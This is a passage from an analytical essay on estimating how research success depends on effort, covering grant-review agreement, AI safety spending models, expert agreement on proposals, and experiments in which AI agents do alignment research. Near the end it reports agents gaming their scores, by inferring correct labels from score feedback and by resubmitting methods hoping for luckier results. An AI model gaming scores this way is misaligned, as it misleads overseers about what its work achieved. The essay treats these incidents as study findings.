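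Even a weak prediction can help a funder that makes thousands of grants. If the funder could afford only half the grants in Fang and colleagues' set, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five points. By their estimate, each grant would then receive about 48 more citations, or roughly a sixth more. The original analysis, which adjusts for the applicant's record, implies an improvement of about 8 percent. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save time by identifying the best fifth of applications and letting the NIH choose among them at random. The calculation suggests that choosing at random would lose some output, though perhaps not enough to justify the reviewers' time.

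Fang and colleagues also note that some of the correlation may not reflect reviewers' judgment. Citations per paper have risen over time, and the NIH has come to require better scores for funding, so recent grants would tend to have both better scores and more citations even if the scores were meaningless. The original analysis found a similar relationship among grants from the same year and committee, so this is unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

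Both analyses compare grants that received funding, so they can show which grants produced more but not the slope, which is how much output the money added. Suppose one applicant would publish ten papers with a grant and nine without it, while another would publish five with a grant and one without it. A reviewer who predicts output perfectly will prefer the first applicant, but the grant would add one paper for the first and four for the second. The NIH also told reviewers to ignore budgets when scoring, so nobody asked them to predict how much more a project would achieve with more money.

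### How far reviewers agree

Kitcher's chemists all hold the same beliefs about their methods, but reviewers who read the same grant application often disagree about it. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, describe an experiment that reproduced the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.08 before the reviewers discussed the applications in panels. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

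Discussion therefore made reviewers agree with their own panel, but not with reviewers in other panels. If it had mainly helped them recognize the better applications, different panels should have moved towards the same ones. This could matter a lot for how researchers are allocated, because in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, disagreement about responsiveness did little harm when each researcher's errors were independent. A panel discussion can turn independent errors into a shared one, and if the field has only one panel, there are no other panels' judgments to offset it.

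A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), has since measured agreement between individual reviewers using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the reviews each application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly regard as good, would take 8 to 14 independent reviews per application.

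Reliability also depends on how widely the scores are spread. The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability of the four funders, even though its reviewers disagreed the least, differing from the average score for an application by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Its scores also had the narrowest spread, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. When most applications are similar, reviewers can nearly agree and still be unable to rank them reliably.

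Better reviewers, even those who know more about the field, would not necessarily give more similar estimates. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, such as a tendency to disagree with everybody else. They had expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more, but these reviewers disagreed about 15 percent more. Experts may notice different real problems, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

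Averaging more reviews would reduce the effect of individual errors, but high reliability does not make a prediction accurate. Fourteen reviewers who share a prejudice against model building would agree closely, and their average score would keep the prejudice. The average also would not show how a project's chance of success changes with the number of people working on it. To estimate that, a funder would have to ask reviewers for a project's chances at different staffing levels, then compare their answers with the outcomes of projects that were staffed at those levels for reasons unrelated to their promise.

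Reviewers seem to find it easier to agree on what not to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application's score was good enough for funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. More expert pairs agreed no more often. This gives some support to Shaw's proposal to let reviewers reject the worst applications and choose among the rest by lottery. But the comparison exaggerates how well reviewers judge poor work. Most of the scoring scale was below the funding threshold, so two reviewers could give a poor application very different scores and still agree to reject it. Their scores differed more on the poorer applications than on the better ones.

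## Whether alignment researchers could estimate success functions

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. To divide alignment researchers among methods as Kitcher's planner divides chemists, someone would need an agreed event that counts as success, a stable list of methods and a count of the people working on each. They would also need to know each method's ceiling and responsiveness.

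### Recognizing success

Kitcher's chemists know the right structure when they see it, but alignment researchers may not recognize a correct answer, as Aleksandr Bowkis and co-authors argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). The paper considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and build a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. Such a safety case could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

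People who can't tell real success from apparent success will estimate the wrong function. Suppose one method has a 0.10 chance of working and a further 0.30 chance of producing a convincing but wrong result, while another has chances of 0.20 and 0.05. The first seems to succeed with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.25, although the second is twice as likely to work. Credit would also favor the first method.

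Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field into research agendas, which are groups of papers with similar methods or aims. Its website links these agendas to what it calls a noncanonical list of *Orthodox Problems*. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. A method could solve one of these problems and do nothing for the other, so its chance of success depends on which problem people want it to solve.

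Kitcher adds the methods' chances because at most one can work. In alignment, developers often combine methods, for example by retraining a model and also monitoring it. If safety required both methods to work, and they were equally responsive, an even split would be best whatever their ceilings. If either method were enough, the best split would depend on how often both fail together. The post *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and co-authors, gives reasons to expect shared failures. Different pieces of research rest on the same assumptions, AI agents share training data, and human researchers share biases.

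Nobody has a record of attempts to align systems far more capable than people, whereas Kitcher's chemists could look up how crystallography had performed on earlier molecules. A bad enough failure might also leave alignment researchers no chance to try again.

### A ranking is not enough

Knowing only how the methods ranked left the best division of the six chemists uncertain by one person. In a larger field, the uncertainty can be much larger. Suppose 400 researchers can choose between two methods that follow Kitcher's first curve, with ceilings of 0.30 and 0.15. The methods are equally responsive, and at most one can work. The table shows how many people should work on the second method, and how many would if they competed for equal shares of the credit.

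| Responsiveness | Researchers needed to reach half the ceiling | On the second method: planner | On the second method: credit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 | 183 | 126 |
| 0.003 | 231 | 84 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 462 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the first method is exactly twice as likely to succeed as the second when both have the same number of researchers. Everyone could know this and still not know whether the second method should have almost half the researchers or none.

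Researchers who knew how fast each method progresses would still need to know the deadline. If researchers make discoveries at a constant rate, responsiveness is proportional to the time available. Suppose one researcher working for a year closes a thousandth of the gap between a method's current chance of success and its ceiling. The three rows then describe the same two methods with deadlines of 20 years, three years and 18 months. Uncertainty about when very capable AI will arrive would be enough to change the best number of people on the second method from 183 to none.

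The amount of work required is at least as uncertain. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the problem could be easy enough to need only a little human labor, or it could need a lot of labor faster than people may be able to provide it.

### Ceilings that depend on many assumptions

An alignment method's ceiling depends on what future AI systems will be like. The review's *Inference-time* entry on steering describes attempts to control a language model by changing its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. The entry lists about ten assumptions behind the approach, including that the model learns fundamentally humanlike concepts and that deceiving people without practice is hard.

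If steering needed all ten assumptions to hold, and each independently had a 0.9 chance of being true, its chance of success would be at most 0.35. If each had a 0.8 chance, the maximum would be 0.11. Two people who disagreed only slightly about each assumption could therefore disagree by more than a factor of three about the maximum. A researcher would also have to judge how the assumptions depend on each other, since they are surely not independent, and whether steering might still be useful if some of them failed.

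With an error of that size in one ceiling, the planner with 400 researchers would misallocate about 29 of them if responsiveness were 0.02, and could misallocate as many as 196 if it were 0.003.

### Lists and headcounts

Counting the people working on each approach should be easier. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which improves a model's behavior by adjusting what it produces. Its estimate for *Weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a weaker model helps to train a stronger one, is between 2 and 20.

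The tenfold range matters less than it seems to. One more person adds about 5 percent less to a method with 20 people than to the same method with two if responsiveness is 0.003, and 30 percent less if it is 0.02. The vague estimate of how many people work on iterative alignment, the large agenda, could matter more. With a responsiveness of 0.003, one more person would add less than a quarter as much if 1,000 people already worked on it as they would if 500 did.

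The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and are not specialists in most of the work. They describe the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "many-to-many", and let people and papers appear under several agendas. One reader pointed out that the entry on their own group's work contained invented titles. The review is a useful guide to the field, but its headcounts are rough guesses.

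The list of methods is a more serious problem because any choice of categories affects the calculation. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher in the field, puts training on human feedback and on a written constitution into one category for teaching models human objectives. The *Shallow review* gives written constitutions a separate entry.

Suppose the first of the two methods above appears on one list as a single method with a ceiling of 0.30, and on another as two methods with ceilings of 0.15 each. The second list then has three equally good methods, so a planner would assign about 133 people to each. Splitting the first method this way raises the number of people on the original second method from 84 to 133 if responsiveness is 0.003, but lowers it from 183 to 133 if responsiveness is 0.02. The second list is right only if work on one half of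 the first method does nothing for the other half, and grouping methods by topic doesn't establish that.

### Curves that modellers have assumed

Some researchers have nevertheless written down success functions for AI safety as a whole, with money in place of people. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending reduces the probability of human extinction by

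φδ₀(1 − e^(−αNx))

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and N people each spend x. The parameter α measures how effective the spending is. This is Kitcher's first curve, with φδ₀ as the ceiling and α as the responsiveness.

Jones did not estimate φ or α from data. The baseline case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of which spending could remove. It also assumes that spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable risk. With these values, the best choice would be to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. When Jones tried wide ranges of values, spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile in most cases.

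Optimal spending depends heavily on how effective the spending is assumed to be. With Jones's other baseline values, optimal spending under the same equation is about 7 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk, and zero if it would eliminate less than about 15 percent. Jones's range for this figure is 0 to 99 percent. For anyone who accepts that range, the results support spending more on safety, but they don't show which safety research to fund.

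*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly a philanthropist should spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. In the model, money buys research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Users can define success themselves. Cook and Corlouer stress that they guessed the inputs, and they encourage users to try their own.

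With their guesses, they calculated the chance of success for different starting budgets.

| Starting budget | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 0.09 |
| $2 billion | 0.22 |
| $4 billion | 0.32 |
| $6 billion | 0.39 |
| $40 billion | 0.67 |

The table looks like the success function that a planner would want, but its inputs are guesses, so it shows only what those guesses imply. It has diminishing returns over the whole range shown, although success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, presumably in part because each additional dollar buys less preparedness than the one before.

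The optimal spending rate in the model also depends on how hard the safety problem is. If AGI will probably arrive around 2030, the funder should spend about 35 percent of its money a year this decade if safety is hard, and 25 percent if it is easy. If AGI will probably arrive around 2040, the funder should spend about 8 percent if safety is hard, and 18 percent if it is easy. So learning that safety is harder than expected should make the funder spend faster if AGI is likely around 2030, but more slowly if it is likely around 2040.

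*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the user enters a median and standard deviation for the research spending needed to make AGI safe. The model treats safety as a problem of unknown difficulty, like Cotton-Barratt's threshold problems, so the success function is the user's own belief about the difficulty.

### What experts prefer

Modellers could try to replace such guesses with the judgment of people who know the field. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how much AI safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

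Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of colleagues outside the pair 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, it matched 49 percent of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 percent, only in the 65 of the 353 comparisons where the researcher had discussed the proposals and was strongly confident.

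Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. After they also limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimate that experts agree on these pairs 77 percent of the time. The figure therefore describes agreement when researchers are most confident and the proposals are easiest for them to tell apart.

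The best AI model in the test, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, only narrowly better than chance. The other leading models all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

The test measures agreement with experts, not accuracy about outcomes. If two researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 87 percent of the time, and even 53 percent agreement would fit each being right 62 percent of the time. But researchers, like grant reviewers, could agree because they share a mistake. A model that often disagrees with experts could also predict outcomes better than they do, although the test gives no evidence that it does.

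Baig and colleagues attribute 17 percent of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Estimating a ceiling requires such judgments, and a few minutes of discussion is unlikely to settle them. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal in total, so more time might improve agreement.

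Even perfectly accurate preferences would not show the slope of a project's success function. The proposals are modeled on projects that would take one or two people four months, and nobody asked how much each would gain from ten more people.

### Agents that leave a record of their effort

Experiments with AI agents come closest to measuring a success function in alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

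Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents, each starting from a different research direction, then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues plotted each agent's score against hours of research.

They also report that researchers often ask how well a direction would "pan out" with a given number of hours of computing, which amounts to asking for a success function. A graph of scores from one run doesn't provide one on its own, because it shows how far the agents got but not how likely they were to get that far. The agents also shared findings and code, so one agent's progress partly reflects the others' work.

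Researchers could estimate the missing success probability from repeated runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained small open models to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. An agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour, sees the score and tries again, for up to 48 hours.

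For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure, drawn from seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

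Chen and colleagues also ran 60 searches on the seven failures. Half started from a human idea and half from one the agents chose, and both did about equally well. The researchers plotted the average best score against the number of methods tried. The same data would give a success function if they instead counted how many runs had passed an agreed score after each number of attempts. Muldoon and Weisberg objected that success probabilities can't be frequencies because scientists work on each project only once, but agents can start the same project from scratch thirty times.

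Thirty runs would give only a rough curve. If half of them succeeded, the estimated chance of success would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.09. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take 2,500 runs. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so 2,500 runs of 48 hours each would cost about $480,000, plus the chips for training. This would be expensive but possible, whereas nobody could hire thousands of separate teams of chemists to study the same molecule.

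Luck can explain some of the rise in such graphs. A line showing the best score so far never falls, and it tends to flatten, even if the agents learn nothing. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the best score will be about five points too high after ten attempts and eight points too high after 150, which would look like progress with diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 methods inflates the agents' result. They tested the chosen methods on separate benchmarks, and the methods improved the models there too.

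### Whether agents should spread out

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it helps to divide agents among research directions. In the study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents that started on different directions made much faster progress than nine that chose for themselves. The second group soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers.

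Chen and colleagues saw similar crowding. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own better answers, and on power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization. But assigning five agents to different human ideas did not improve their results. Perhaps a popular approach was close to the best available for these failures, in which case spreading out would not be optimal under Kitcher's formulas either.

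The crowding makes the records less useful for estimating success functions. If nearly every attempt uses the same technique, the curve shows how success with that technique depends on effort but provides very little information about neglected techniques. Learning about those requires making agents try them. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy in an automated audit.

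Researchers could also use agents to test the models of scientific communities. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a system of about ten thousand research agents that compete for grants of computing time. Its designers can change the proportion of mavericks and followers, the types that Weisberg and Muldoon introduced, and run the system again. Asaria and colleagues favor grants over central planning because a planner would have to know which questions will prove productive. They have not yet compared their system with a planner that has the same amount of computing.

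### Failures that nobody can score

There is some evidence that results on small models carry over to larger ones. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also had one Claude model retrain an early version of a stronger one. After 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

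Wen and colleagues were less successful when they tried one of their agents' best ideas on a model that Anthropic uses in its products. The improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the idea poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

In all these tests, the researchers could score the result. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor to measure in weaker models, so agents have no score to improve. Progress is probably also fastest on the failures that people can score. If each test takes half an hour, researchers can make 144 attempts in three days, but they can make only one if the failure appears only after a system has worked for three days. Someone who estimated responsiveness from failures that are quick to test could be wrong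 by a factor of more than a hundred about the slow ones.

A benchmark may also fail to measure what people care about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, reports case studies in which the scores agents try to raise often don't capture the purpose of the alignment task. Researchers who read the agents' long records often misunderstood what had happened.

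Agents sometimes raise a score without solving the problem. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Each undetected case would make a method look more responsive than it is.

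The chance of success also depends on how long results take to check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on several scientific fields for a few weeks and estimated that fully reviewing the output would take months. Where checking is the bottleneck, adding researchers may barely raise the chance of a success that people can rely on.

One partial remedy would be to use the history of AI models as a track record. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which alignment failures will appear in the next generation of models, using only what people knew about earlier generations. They also suggest forecasting whether a method will work before running it. Both kinds of forecast could be checked within a year or so. The forecasts would be less informative about systems that differ sharply from all earlier ones.

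### What rough estimates can and cannot do

A funder can make a reasonable decision without an exact success function. In the example with 400 researchers, suppose the funder knows that the first method's ceiling is twice the second's, but thinks responsiveness could be any of the three values. The next table shows the chance of success for the division that is best for each value.

| On the first and second method | Responsiveness 0.02 | Responsiveness 0.003 | Responsiveness 0.0015 |
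|---|---|---|---|
| 217 and 183 | 0.442 | 0.207 | 0.119 |
| 316 and 84 | 0.422 | 0.217 | 0.131 |
| 400 and 0 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.135 |

The middle division is never more than 5 percent worse than the best one, so the funder can choose it without finding out which value of responsiveness is right, even though the largest value is more than 13 times the smallest. The best argument for making rough estimates is that they may show that one division is acceptable in every case that people take seriously. A single best guess would not show this. A funder who was sure that responsiveness was 0.0015 would lose a third of the possible chance of success if it was really 0.02.

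But the funder's success depends on having considered the right cases. All three values assume Kitcher's first curve, in which even the first researcher on a method makes progress. Suppose instead that the second method achieves nothing with fewer than 150 people, while the first has a responsiveness of 0.003. The 84 people on the second method would then achieve nothing, and the compromise that looked safest would have a 0.184 chance of success, compared with 0.210 if everyone worked on the first method.

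Publishing an estimate could also do harm if researchers choose methods to earn credit. Suppose responsiveness is really 0.02. Well-informed researchers would put 126 people on the second method, giving a 0.437 chance of success. If a respected survey convinced them all that responsiveness was 0.003, nobody would work on the second method and the chance of success would fall to 0.300. Without the survey, their guesses would probably have varied, and those who guessed higher would have worked on the second method. A funder could guard against this by publishing a range of estimates, or by paying some people to work on the method that the estimates make unattractive.

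The problems with measurable success functions may also be the ones that least need a plan for dividing people among them. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that human researchers can work on vaguer and riskier ones. If that happens, the best estimates of success functions will describe how agents' results improve with more computing time. Human researchers will be choosing among problems that nobody knows how to score, and the agents' records will barely help them decide how many people each problem needs.
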